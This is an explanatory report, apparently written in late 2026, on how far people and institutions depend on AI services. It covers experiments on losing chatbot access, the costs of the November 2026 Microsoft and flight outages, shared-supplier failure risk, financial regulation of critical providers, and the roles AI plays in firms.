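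An experiment needs a group that never had AI to detect a shortfall, and a 2026 laboratory experiment included one. Researchers gave 71 American undergraduates timed tests in verbal reasoning, mathematics and writing, using material from a graduate school entrance exam. They randomly assigned each student to work without AI, to work with ChatGPT throughout, or to expect ChatGPT and then lose it to a staged computer fault.

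Students with ChatGPT did better in mathematics but not in verbal reasoning. Those who lost access to it wrote significantly less, and took longer over the tasks, than students who worked without it and had never expected to have it. The preliminary results don't show that they reasoned worse, and their shorter essays weren't necessarily worse.

Lost skill can't explain the difference. The experiment randomly selected which students lost ChatGPT, so the groups should have been about equally able at the start, and an hour is too short to forget how to write. The students who lost it may have planned to leave the hard parts to ChatGPT and had to start again, or they may simply have been annoyed. Losing any useful tool they had been promised might have had the same effect, but the experiment had no group that lost something other than AI. The shortfall would probably fade once people accepted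 that the AI was gone. The slower loss of skill from months of delegation would add to it.

At the end, the researchers offered the students another AI system to improve their answers, without telling them that it gave wrong ones. Those who had lost ChatGPT were more likely to replace their own answers with the wrong ones. If this holds outside the laboratory, switching to an unfamiliar AI system during an outage is risky because people may check its work less carefully than usual. But each group had only about 24 students, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 0.8 standard deviations or more. Someone should repeat it with more people before anyone bases plans on the result.

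*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a longer withdrawal in people's ordinary work. The researchers asked frequent users in South Korea to go without chatbots for four working days, keep a diary and then give an interview. Ten people completed the study. Six were students, and the others included a junior programmer, an English teacher and a DJ.

All ten participants got through the four days, but not easily. They put off some tasks and dropped others. One, who usually had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor, decided that the emails didn't have to be perfect. Participants went back to search engines, which now felt like hard work, and asked other people for help, which some found more useful than a chatbot. They often underestimated how long a task would take without AI, and one adjusted her schedule or worked overtime as a result.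 These underestimates are a good reason to doubt surveys that ask people how they would cope without AI.

Several also liked that they understood their work better when they had to follow the reasoning themselves, and that the results felt like their own.

The participants believed that AI had held back their skills, and the programmer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Oh and colleagues interpret the difficulties mainly as a sign that people had arranged their work around instant help, not that their ability had declined. Their study can't settle which explanation is right because it had no comparison group and no measurements from before the participants used AI. It shows that losing AI was unpleasant and slowed people down, but not that they became less able than they were before using it.

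The study may also have missed the worst cases. Participants knew in advance that they would lose AI, so they could plan for it. One student said she would not have taken part in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't think she could. She had no earlier way of working to return to, like the small factories that started out on purchased electricity.

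The two colonoscopy studies come closer to measuring whether people at work fall below their old level when they lose AI, because they compared doctors' unaided results before and after the doctors had used it. Only the Polish study found a significant decline, so the answer is still largely unknown.

### What two failures in November 2026 cost

Email and air travel offer a useful comparison because people have had decades to build their work around them. Both failed in the same week of November 2026. On Thursday 12 November, Microsoft's email service stopped working for many customers, and the failure spread to other products, including the video-meeting software Teams and the AI assistant Copilot. Microsoft restored the last services about 36 hours later, according to the law firm Bracewell's *You Haven’t Got Mail* (2026). On Friday 13 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped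 flights across the country for more than four hours after an upgrade overloaded old equipment, according to CityNews' *Could everything be broken?* (2026).

The Anderson Economic Group, an American consultancy, estimated that the Microsoft outage cost roughly $7 billion and the flight stoppage cost $1.9 billion, according to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026).

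Nobody can observe the cost of an email outage directly. Analysts usually have to multiply several guesses:

cost = users × share seriously disrupted × hours lost × value of an hour × share of the work never made up

About 430 million people use the affected products. AEG assumed that most of them were only inconvenienced, and that up to 26 million on Thursday and 51 million on Friday were disrupted enough to cause a loss, according to Antena 3's *Las 18 horas de desconexión de Microsoft*. That makes up to 77 million days of disrupted work. Spread over 77 million days, $7 billion comes to about $91 a day, or two hours' work at roughly $45 an hour. If people made up half of the lost work the following week, the true cost would be $3.5 billion. AEG's chief executive called the estimate a starting point and said he did not know the full extent of the losses.

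Other estimates differ widely. Takvim's *Dünyaya 17 milyar dolarlık dijital fatura! Microsoft çöktü, ABD'de uçuşlar durdu* (2026) reports figures from Kovrr and CyberCube, two firms that model cyber risk. Infobae's *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones* (2026) reports an estimate from the credit-rating firm Morningstar DBRS.

| Estimate by | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
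| Kovrr | Lost working hours and productivity | About $16 billion |
| AEG | Lost productivity | About $7 billion |
| Kovrr | Losses that insurers will pay | About $700 million |
| Morningstar DBRS | Losses that insurers will pay | $300–500 million |
| CyberCube | Losses that insurers will pay | Probably under $100 million |

Insured losses are smaller partly because policies limit when they pay. Some cover only malicious attacks, and this was a technical fault. Others pay only after a waiting period, which Infobae puts at four hours for small companies and 12 hours or more for large ones. A company must also prove that it lost earnings or paid extra costs, and an afternoon of idle staff time may not count.

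But the gap also reflects doubt about the harm. Infobae reports that Andrea DeField, an American lawyer, asked whether companies had lost revenue or only received it later. A shop that sells through promotional emails might be able to prove lost sales, while most offices could send the same messages on Monday. CyberCube said its estimate was low partly because companies quickly switched to other ways of communicating, according to CafeF's *Sự cố Microsoft 365* (2026).

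People's accounts fit that explanation. Chicago Crusader's *Microsoft restores Outlook, Teams after daylong global outage* recounts that some American workers phoned colleagues or walked over to their desks, and some went home early. Small businesses found it harder to reach their customers. In Australia the outage cut video links to courtrooms, and some job seekers missed online interviews. A missed interview can be harder to make up for than a late email, because the job seeker may not get another.

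The flight estimate rests on better data because public records list every cancelled or delayed flight. *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost Travelers Nearly $2 Billion* (Mathews, 2026) describes how AEG counted delays and cancellations from Friday to Monday and subtracted the number on a normal day, to exclude disruption that would have happened anyway. AEG then put a value on passengers' lost time and added their spending on hotels, meals and ground transport. For passengers who gave up their trips, it used the price of the trip, although many trips are worth more than that to the traveller. Cancellations made up almost $1.6 billion of the total and delays $378 million.

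The $1.9 billion covers only passengers. The research firm Bernstein estimated that four large airlines also lost $345 million in profit before tax, Takvim reports. Flights stopped for a little over four hours, but airlines were still cancelling flights on Monday because planes and crews had ended up in the wrong places.

AEG also compared these losses with the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, which affected about 50 million people and cost $10.7 billion in today's money, or about $214 per person. The Microsoft outage affected over eight times as many people and cost about $17 per person. The events differed in length and location, so this comparison is very rough, but losing electricity was much worse than losing email.

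### Why these costs say little about AI

Scaling one of these totals by the number of people who use AI would produce a meaningless figure. According to the official findings reported in IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026), AI caused neither failure. Copilot failed along with Microsoft's email, but none of the estimates separates the cost of losing Copilot from the cost of losing everything else, and most of the complaints were about email.

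If the formula were applied to AI, its guesses would have almost no evidence to support them. The American survey data on working hours suggest AI saves each user about 27 minutes in an eight-hour day. An analyst who assumed that each user loses two hours in a day without AI, the figure that fits AEG's email estimate, would get a total more than four times as large as one based on the 27 minutes.

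Even 27 minutes could be an underestimate, because it counts only the lost benefit and leaves out any shortfall. The hypothetical billing team would lose 68 per cent of its output. Nobody knows how many real teams are in that position, and a small number of them could account for most of the loss from an outage.

Email and chatbots also differ in how easily people can replace them. Email connects people, so when it fails, everyone who works together has the same problem at once and has to agree on another way to communicate. Someone who loses a chatbot can often open a rival's or do the task unaided without telling anyone. But a phone call can replace an email in seconds, while some tasks given to AI would take people far longer. Nobody can read 780,000 lines of unfamiliar code in an afternoon, for example.

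An analyst can't estimate the cost of a month without AI by multiplying the cost of one day by thirty. Most offices could catch up on a day's email by the following week, but a four-hour halt to flights disrupted travel for four days. How disruptive a long AI outage would be probably depends on the activity. A marketing department could delay a campaign, but a company whose AI system answers customers all day would have to find people to answer them or leave them waiting.

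## How shared suppliers turn many separate uses into one common risk

If a company uses AI to answer its customers and keeps a second AI service ready, people may not need to take over when the first fails. But two services with different owners can run on the same computers, so one fault can stop both. Engineers call this a common cause failure.

### The layers beneath an AI service

An insurer might buy one AI product to answer customers and another, from a different company, to summarise claims. Its staff would see two suppliers, but each product sends its requests to a model that runs in the cloud, on computers that a company rents out over the internet. Those computers are in data centres, which need electricity.

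| Layer | What it provides | Who can lose service if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The screen, the login and the instructions to the model | Users of that product |
| Model | The AI itself and the software that runs it | Users of every product built on that model |
| Cloud | Rented computers, storage and networks | Users of every model and product in that part of the cloud |
| Data centre | The building, chips and cooling | Everyone whose work runs there and can't move elsewhere |
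| Power | Electricity | Users of every data centre on that supply without enough backup |

The insurer's two products may share every layer but the top one. If both use the same model, a fault in it stops customer service and claims together. Even if they use different models, those models may run in the same cloud. A fault in a shared layer doesn't always stop both products, because data centres usually have batteries and generators, and a well-designed service can move its work to another site.

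Real services also depend on parts the table doesn't show, including systems that check logins, deliver web pages and route traffic, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), which reports research by the internet-measurement company Ookla. A user may see the same error message whichever part has failed. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that users of AI products quickly saw the effects of an October 2025 fault in an Amazon database service and of another, nine days later, in a Microsoft service that directs web traffic.

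Every layer a product depends on adds downtime. If each of five layers works 99.95 per cent of the time, each is down for about 4.4 hours a year. A product that needs all five is down for about 22 hours a year if they fail at different times. Luke Kehoe, an analyst at Ookla, similarly says that businesses using AI take on the AI provider's risk as well as the cloud's.

The insurer would struggle to find out which layers its products share. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a group the Bank of England convenes with industry, describe work to make the AI supply chain easier to see. Supply arrangements also change, sometimes in ways a customer wouldn't guess. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX's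 AI business, SpaceXAI, makes Grok, a direct rival to Claude. A customer who keeps Grok as a substitute for Claude may therefore have both running in the same city.

### The outage of 3 September 2026

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed on the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026. Several Claude models began returning errors at 6:23 Pacific time and Grok failed at 6:30, according to status pages cited in CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, failed more than an hour later. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations.

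| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 | About 10:05 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 | 8:17, then a further spell of errors | A routing error |

Some users of all three services therefore had trouble at the same time for at least 34 minutes. ITPro reports that OpenAI declared its problems over at 9:15, while Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) gives the time as 9:55. Some people also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google had not confirmed a widespread failure, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

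SpaceXAI confirmed the Memphis outage and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so the fault reached at least one other company. It did not name the partners or explain the cause. Anthropic has not said whether the outage was connected to Claude's errors.

The Claude and Grok outages are still likely to be linked. Anthropic rents computers in Memphis and blamed infrastructure for its outage, and the two services failed within seven minutes of each other. Only some Claude models had errors, as one would expect if Anthropic lost one site and kept others. Claude's earlier start is only weak evidence against a link, because the start time on a status page is when a company noticed a problem or chose to say it began.

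The lease complicates this explanation. If Anthropic had taken all of Colossus 1, Grok should have been running somewhere else, and a fault inside that building would not have stopped both. Something that served more than one building, such as a network or power supply, would have had to fail. SpaceXAI's statement mentions only a "Memphis compute center", so outsiders can't check the explanation.

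The link to ChatGPT is much weaker. Dir.bg's *Защо ChatGPT, Claude и Grok спряха едновременно на 3 септември* points out that a fault in Memphis could explain the trouble with Grok and some Claude models but not with ChatGPT. ITPro found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had reported no cloud downtime that day, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said its services were working normally. These reports make a fault at a shared cloud or network company a less likely explanation.

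Some users on X suggested that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, because ChatGPT failed after the other two, but it was also mid-morning on the American east coast, when use ordinarily rises. Overload can also happen without extra users. In an earlier outage, according to OpenAI, a routing change sent far too much traffic to a small part of its capacity, making ChatGPT unavailable on the web for about 40 minutes. A routing error could also have caused the September outage.

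The two explanations can both be true. Extra traffic could have exposed a routing fault, or caused the errors that came after OpenAI fixed the fault. Testing either possibility would require ChatGPT's traffic figures from that morning, which OpenAI has not published, so the idea that displaced users brought down ChatGPT remains conjecture.

### What a second supplier is worth

A service that works 99 per cent of the time is down for 1 per cent of the year, or about 88 hours. Suppose a firm has two such services and can use either. If they fail independently, the share of the year when both are down is

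0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The firm then has AI 99.99 per cent of the time and is without it for about 53 minutes a year.

Now suppose half of each service's downtime has a shared cause. Both are down together for 0.5 per cent of the year, whatever else happens, and the rest of their downtime adds only a little more. In general, if each service is down for a share *u* of the year, and a share *β* of that downtime has a common cause, the pair is down for roughly

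βu + (1 − β)²u²

The first term is shared downtime and the second is coincidence. With *u* at 0.01:

| Share of downtime with a common cause | Time without either service, per year |
|---|---|
| None | 53 minutes |
| 1% | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 10% | 9½ hours |
| 50% | 44 hours |
| All | 88 hours |

If a common cause accounts for 1 per cent of each service's downtime, the time without AI roughly doubles. If it accounts for 50 per cent, the pair works about 99.5 per cent of the time, leaving the firm without AI for about 44 hours a year. That is better than one service but well below 99.99 per cent. A third supplier with the same shared weakness would hardly help, because only 13 minutes of the 44 hours come from separate failures that happen to overlap. The firm would gain far more from a supplier that used different data centres, even if that supplier were less reliable.

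Nobody has published a figure for *β* for the main AI services, and a single outage is too little evidence to estimate it. On the morning of 3 September, Claude and Grok had trouble at the same time for 2 hours 46 minutes. If both normally worked 99 per cent of the time and failed independently, they would take over three years to accumulate that much joint downtime. At 98 per cent, they would take less than a year. Some users also kept partial service throughout.

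The formula assumes that the firm can switch instantly. If the main service's 88 hours of downtime came as two-hour outages, there would be about 44 of them. Taking ten minutes to switch each time would leave the firm without service for over seven hours a year, many times the 53 minutes in the best case. Some firms would take much longer to switch because they would have to test their instructions on a model that behaves differently.

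Relying on a second supplier also assumes that it has spare capacity. Suppose three services are the same size and each can handle 20 per cent more than its usual traffic. If one fails, a rival overloads once it takes on more than a fifth of the failed service's users. If two fail, the third overloads once it takes on more than a tenth of their combined users. Services with separate buildings, power and software can still fail together because customers use each as a backup for the others.

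A backup that works for one firm may not work for everyone at once. After the September outage, an analyst at the research firm Forrester advised businesses to adopt "multi-model strategies", ITPro reports. This is sensible advice for a single business, especially if its fallback also includes a way to work without AI. But if most businesses follow it and the suppliers add no spare capacity, a large failure will send more traffic to the suppliers still running, and send it faster. A firm can pay a supplier to reserve capacity, but that leaves less for other firms unless the supplier builds more.

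### Whether AI services fail more often

Ookla's research suggests that disruptions to AI services have become much more common. It used American reports to Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. Ookla counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports, so two services disrupted on the same date counted as two days. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot together had six disruption days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

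Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* (2026) attributes Claude's total to its rapid adoption and growth. Much of it may also come from Ookla's threshold, which was ten times the median number of daily reports over the whole period. Claude received almost no reports until the middle of July 2025. If every day before then was quieter than every day after, the median day was only about the 40th quietest of the 275 that followed. Ten times that day's reports is a fairly low threshold for a service with many more users by 2026, because three times the users would send about three times the reports at the same failure rate.

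ChatGPT's count has the opposite problem, because its many users report faults every day and a bad day has to be very bad to reach ten times the median. ChatGPT received about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025, one of the largest totals for any AI service in the data. The counts therefore can't show which service is more reliable, but they are somewhat better evidence of a general rise. The three services other than Claude went from at most six disruption days in early 2025 to 12 a year later, though these are small numbers. However, ChatGPT's median daily reports were lower in April 2026 than a year before.

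A Downdetector report shows that somebody noticed a problem, but not how long it lasted, how many requests failed, or whether the fault lay with the AI company, the cloud or the user's own connection. People may also report more faults because they care more about the service, in which case a rise in reports is weak evidence of failing services and somewhat better evidence of growing use. Reports about Copilot, for example, come mostly on weekdays, as one would expect of a tool people use at work.

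The count does help in judging how easily the September outages could have coincided by chance. Claude had a disruption on 39 of the 90 days in the first quarter. If it was still disrupted that often in September, and each disruption began at a random time of day, the chance of one starting within seven minutes of a given Grok failure was about 1 in 240. If Grok failed 20 times a year, such a coincidence would happen about once every twelve years. These odds and the Memphis lease support a shared cause for the Claude and Grok outages, but don't prove it.

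### Which suppliers financial regulators treat as critical

Governments have gone further in finance than in any other sector in assessing dependence on technology companies. Banks must usually keep taking payments and deposits even when a supplier fails, and trouble at one bank can spread to others. Supervisors therefore look at suppliers that many banks share, as well as each bank's own contracts.

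In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets financial regulators designate a technology provider as critical and oversee it directly. Article 31 of the act sets out four criteria:

- how badly a large-scale failure of the provider would disrupt financial services, given the number of its financial customers and their total assets
- how important those customers are to the financial system
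- how far financial firms rely on the provider for critical or important functions, whether directly or through subcontractors
- how hard the provider would be to replace, because real alternatives are lacking or because moving data and work elsewhere is difficult

These criteria come close to a test of dependence, because they include the lack of a substitute. The mention of subcontractors also matters for AI, because a bank with no contract with an AI company may still rely on its model through another vendor's product.

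Regulators named 19 critical providers in 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company that sells only AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. According to CNA, DORA's joint oversight director, Marc Andries, told Reuters before a Paris event on 2 December 2026 that AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future. He gave no timetable. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI company to join the list "sooner rather than later". Francesco Mazzaferro, who heads the secretariat of the European Systemic Risk Board, linked eligibility to wider use of AI by financial institutions.

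These forecasts come from people who help run or advise on the system, so they deserve some weight. They also imply that the officials thought AI companies did not yet clearly meet the test. The last criterion may be the hardest for an AI company to meet, because many banks could replace one company's model with another's more easily than they could move all their data to a different cloud.

The British regime is similar. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Treasury may designate a provider if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how material the services are to essential activities, and how many and what kinds of firms use them. The act doesn't list ease of replacement separately, though the failure of a service with a ready substitute would be less of a threat.

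The Treasury has designated the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. International Adviser reports that the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority began overseeing them jointly in July 2026. All four companies sell cloud computing, and several also supply AI models through it, so banks already get some of their AI from a company under this oversight. The regulators oversee only a provider's resilience and do not authorise it as they would a bank. Financial firms remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for failures.

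### How far British finance shares its AI suppliers

The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed financial firms about AI in 2024 and again in 2026. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) and the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) report the new results. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gives the provider shares for 2024. A high-materiality system is one that a firm rates as especially important to its business, and a third-party system comes from an outside supplier.

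| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality AI systems | 35% | 53% |
| High-materiality share of all AI systems | 16% | 7% |
| Three largest cloud providers' share | 73% | 79% |
| Three largest model providers' share | 44% | 54% |

Third parties now supply more than half of the most important ("high-materiality") AI systems, and fewer companies supply a larger share of the models. High-materiality systems make up a much smaller share of all AI systems than before, so those from third parties fell from about 5.6 to 3.7 per cent of the total. On these figures, the number of third-party high-materiality systems still rose by at least half, because firms reported more high-materiality systems than in 2024 and a larger share of them came from third parties.

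Some of that rise may come from a change in who answered, as the number of respondents grew from 118 in 2024 to 196 in 2026. The scope of the questions also changed. Most of the detailed results come from 105 full responses and, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out, describe those firms rather than the whole sector. The ten firms with the most AI systems reported 43 per cent of all systems and 62 per cent of the high-materiality ones, so a few large institutions strongly affect the totals.

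A firm may also be able to do without a high-materiality system. Most AI agents at these firms recommend actions to people, who then decide, and only 2 per cent of respondents had agents with broad autonomy. If a system that only recommends goes down, its users can often carry on more slowly. Exit plans are better evidence of dependence. Firms described many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, yet only a minority had tested their plans for leaving. The rest, like the billing team with its unrehearsed fallback, don't know whether their plans work.

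Firms often know little about the AI systems they buy. Only 24 per cent reported deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77 per cent for systems they had built themselves. For the most important third-party systems, 81 per cent relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract. A contract can entitle a bank to compensation for an outage, but the bank can't learn from it that two of its suppliers rent the same building.

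The combined share of the three largest providers could be the same at very different levels of risk. If three model companies each had 18 per cent of the relationships, their total would be 54 per cent, and the failure of one would affect 18 per cent. If one had 40 per cent and the other two had 7 per cent each, the total would be the same, but the failure of the largest would affect more than twice as many relationships.

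### Shared errors and shared costs

Firms can share a risk even when every service keeps running. If an update makes a model slightly worse at recognising fraud, every bank that uses the model may miss the same kind of fraud in the same week. Members of the AI Consortium noted that suppliers often change their models at short notice, which leaves firms little time to test the new version. Some also thought failures could affect several firms at once even if their models differed, because their systems act quickly and depend on the same things.

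An outage is obvious, but a bank may not notice for months that a model's answers have become worse. Comparing its results with those of other banks won't help if they all use the same model. A second supplier can fill in during an outage and also help staff notice worse answers, because disagreement between the two models gives them a reason to look more closely. The benefit is smaller if the two companies trained their models on much the same data.

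Research published by the European Central Bank on 18 November 2026 concluded that the same AI technology could expose institutions to common risks even when they used it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, one faulty model could mislead both a lender that scores loan applications and a fund that picks shares. Even a bank that uses no AI would suffer if many of the companies it lends to lost their AI service for a month. The researchers recommend better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers. Their paper makes a reasonable case that the risk exists, but the call for better data suggests that its size is still largely unknown.

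The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) similarly describes AI as deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. It also describes a connection through money, since the financing of AI investment has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". A shared supplier might therefore fail because it runs out of funds, and its lenders could include banks that use its models, which would then lose both the service and the money they lent.

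A supplier that customers can't easily leave can also raise its prices. The credit-rating firm Moody's warned that a few dominant AI companies could gain control over the price of AI services, according to FStech's *AI is making big banks dependent on tech firms, Moody’s says*. Token prices fell during 2026, which suggests that this had not happened yet, at least for Ramp's customers. Such control would be more likely where customers had no tested way to leave.

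The FCA now expects firms to stress-test their AI systems, keep fallbacks and understand how far they rely on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). A bank can do much of this alone, for example by switching to its backup model on a quiet Sunday and checking the results. But it can't find out alone whether that model's supplier would have enough capacity if all the other banks switched to it on the same weekday morning. Someone would have to add up the demand from all the banks' fallback plans and compare the total with the suppliers' capacity.

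## In what ways AI could become foundational

The harm caused by an AI failure depends on what people use the AI for as well as on who supplies it. A film distributor, a benefits office and an AI laboratory might all use the same model from the same supplier. If it failed, the distributor's subtitles would be late, some benefits claimants would have no money for rent, and the laboratory would postpone some experiments.

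*AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) treats AI as capital, labour, infrastructure, a general-purpose technology and an emerging economic institution, all at once. Because one chatbot could fit most of these categories, they are less useful for judging dependence than five roles AI can have for its users: a general input that firms buy much as they buy electricity, a component inside other software, a replacement for labour, a decision-maker in institutions, and a producer of further technology, including AI itself.

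The table gives one case of each. The recovery times are rough judgements, since nobody has measured them.

| Role | Case | What would stop | If one supplier fails | If all AI stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General input | Film subtitles | New subtitles | Another model, within days | Translators, in weeks or months |
| Component | Email | Sorting and suggested replies, perhaps delivery | The software maker changes model, in days or weeks | Fixed rules, in days or weeks |
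| Labour | Data entry | New records | Another model, within days | Newly hired clerks, in weeks |
| Decisions | Benefit claims | New awards | Another model, after weeks or months of testing | A cruder rule within days, trained officers in months |
| Further technology | AI research | Some experiments and new code | An older or rival model, within days | Researchers, at once but more slowly |

### A general input bought like electricity

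A subtitling company can send each script to a model, pay by the token, and know as little about the model as a baker knows about power stations. Its protection is that several suppliers sell much the same thing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a website where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model stood at 1,503 points, OpenAI's at 1,481 and that of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, at 1,424. The ratings work like those in chess, where a player who is *d* points ahead should win with probability

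1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Voters would therefore be expected to prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 per cent of the time, and to DeepSeek's about 61 per cent of the time. Few viewers would notice that difference in a subtitle. It matters more in long, difficult tasks, which votes on single answers hardly test. All these companies have since released newer models. The best open-weight model was 3.3 per cent behind, compared with 0.5 per cent in August 2024.

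AI differs from electricity in two ways. A kilowatt-hour is the same from any power station, but a new model may translate jokes differently or exceed the limit on line length, so the company has to test it. But a company can keep a copy of an open-weight model, whereas it can't easily store a year's supply of electricity.

If all AI stopped, the company would need translators, and how soon it found them would depend on how many had stayed in the trade. Zeytoon-Nejad suggests that AI, like electricity, could bring gains in almost every industry. But Anthropic (2026) found that so far people and firms use Claude mostly for a small number of tasks. If that continues, AI will be an important purchase for some trades, such as programming and translation, and a minor one for most others.

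### A component inside other software

Many people use AI without buying it, because it comes inside another product. Amarda Shehu, an AI researcher and the chief AI officer of a large public university, gives email as an example in *Beyond the AGI Spectacle*. Email programs first did simple spam filtering, then sorted messages by importance, then suggested replies. Now they can handle whole exchanges and arrange meetings with little human help.

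Which functions would stop if the AI gave no answer depends on how the programmers chose to handle that case. Without suggested replies, a user loses a few seconds. A spam filter that stops working can either let every message through or hold every message back. For someone who receives 30 wanted messages and 70 unwanted ones a day, letting them all through is a nuisance, but holding them all back cuts that person off from colleagues. The user can't fix this because they have no contract with the model's supplier and may not even know the supplier exists. Only the software maker can change the model or go back to fixed rules, such as a list of blocked senders.

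Software that AI wrote, by contrast, keeps running when the AI stops. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code alone makes 2.6 million public commits (saved sets of changes) a week on GitHub, or 4.5 per cent of the total. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Almost none of those programs would fail if Claude did, unless they also send requests to a model as they run. The figures suggest how much software *maintenance* may come to need AI, but a count of programs that need a model while running would be a better measure of AI's role in running software.

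Software makers can keep AI's role small by making it optional. For example, an accounting program that uses AI to suggest a category for each payment can run without it and leave the category box empty, as it did before.

### A replacement for labour

Data entry is one of the jobs AI is closest to taking over. Anthropic estimates how much of each occupation Claude can do by counting the tasks people use it for and weighting each by Claude's success rate and the task's importance to the job. It found that Claude could do large parts of data entry keyers' work, though Claude succeeds less often as tasks get longer.

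Take an invented records office where typing up forms is 70 per cent of the job, sorting out illegible or contradictory forms is 20 per cent, and telephoning people for missing details is 10 per cent. If Claude succeeds at 90 per cent of the typing and 40 per cent of the difficult forms, and makes no calls, its share of the job is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.71

The time it takes to replace AI's labour depends on how long the job takes to learn and whether anyone is left to teach it. For the experienced programmers described earlier, it was five years. If an office used AI to replace seven of its ten clerks and the AI stopped, the remaining three would still know the whole job and could train new clerks to be useful within a week or two. An office that had kept no clerks would first have to work out what its own forms meant.

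AI labour also fails differently from human labour. Zeytoon-Nejad notes that it doesn't tire and that a firm can copy it almost instantly. But copies of one model share its faults, so they can all stop working at once, which rarely happens with a group of clerks. The copies usually all recover together too.

As of 2026, AI's role in work still seems modest. By workers' own estimates, AI assists with only about 6 per cent of American working hours, and Anthropic found that people on Claude's website more often worked through a task with it than handed it the whole task. AI's role may stay modest for some time because some tasks are long and some parts of a job need a person to make phone calls.

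### A maker of decisions in institutions

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week. AI decides 900 of them, and ten officers handle the rest and any appeals. If the AI stops, the officers can each decide 40 ordinary claims a week, or 400 in total, so the queue grows by 600 a week. Hiring and training 20 more officers takes 12 weeks, by which time 7,200 people are waiting. The 30 officers can then decide 1,200 claims a week, which shortens the queue by 200 a week and clears it after another 36 weeks. Someone who claims when the queue is longest waits six weeks.

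But an institution, unlike a factory, can change the rule. The office could pay every waiting claim provisionally and check it later. If a fifth of claimants are ineligible, it would have paid 1,440 ineligible people by week 12 and would have to ask for the money back. That is expensive and unpleasant, but far better than leaving 5,760 eligible people with nothing. Whether the office can do this depends on the law and its budget, and it could settle both questions before any failure.

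Outsiders cannot easily tell how many decisions AI already makes. Shehu describes universities where scheduling assistants began to confirm times as well as propose them, and where systems began to tell staff which tasks deserved attention. A claims officer might start by accepting one AI recommendation and end up approving 200 a day. The officer is still the decision-maker on paper, but may no longer be able to decide a claim alone. So although only 2 per cent of surveyed British financial firms had agents with broad autonomy, those firms may rely on AI's judgement more than that figure suggests.

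Nogay (2026), in *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)*, tries to quantify this role by multiplying two scores from 0 to 1. One is for how far AI decides and acts without people, and the other is for how deeply it is built into energy, data and physical systems. The result is high only if both scores are high. Electricity grids get 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.49, and manufacturing gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Nogay says these values are illustrative, not measured. Even with real measurements, the result would not reflect whether anything could replace the AI, so a grid whose operators practise manual control every month would score the same as one whose operators have all retired.

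Appeals may limit the role. When a student challenges a decision that an algorithm helped to make, Shehu observes, the system's average accuracy doesn't answer the question "Why me?" An office that has to give each claimant a reason needs somebody who understands the rules, and that person is also its fallback. (Whether the public keeps its influence over an institution that decides this way is a separate question.)

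### A producer of further technology, including AI

AI also helps people invent things, and the best-documented case is AI research. In one public test, AI went from reproducing about 20 per cent of published results in 2024 to nearly all of them fifteen months later. Such tests show what AI can do in research but, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues, they can't show how much it speeds up AI development. Outsiders have to rely on the companies to learn how researchers use that ability at work.

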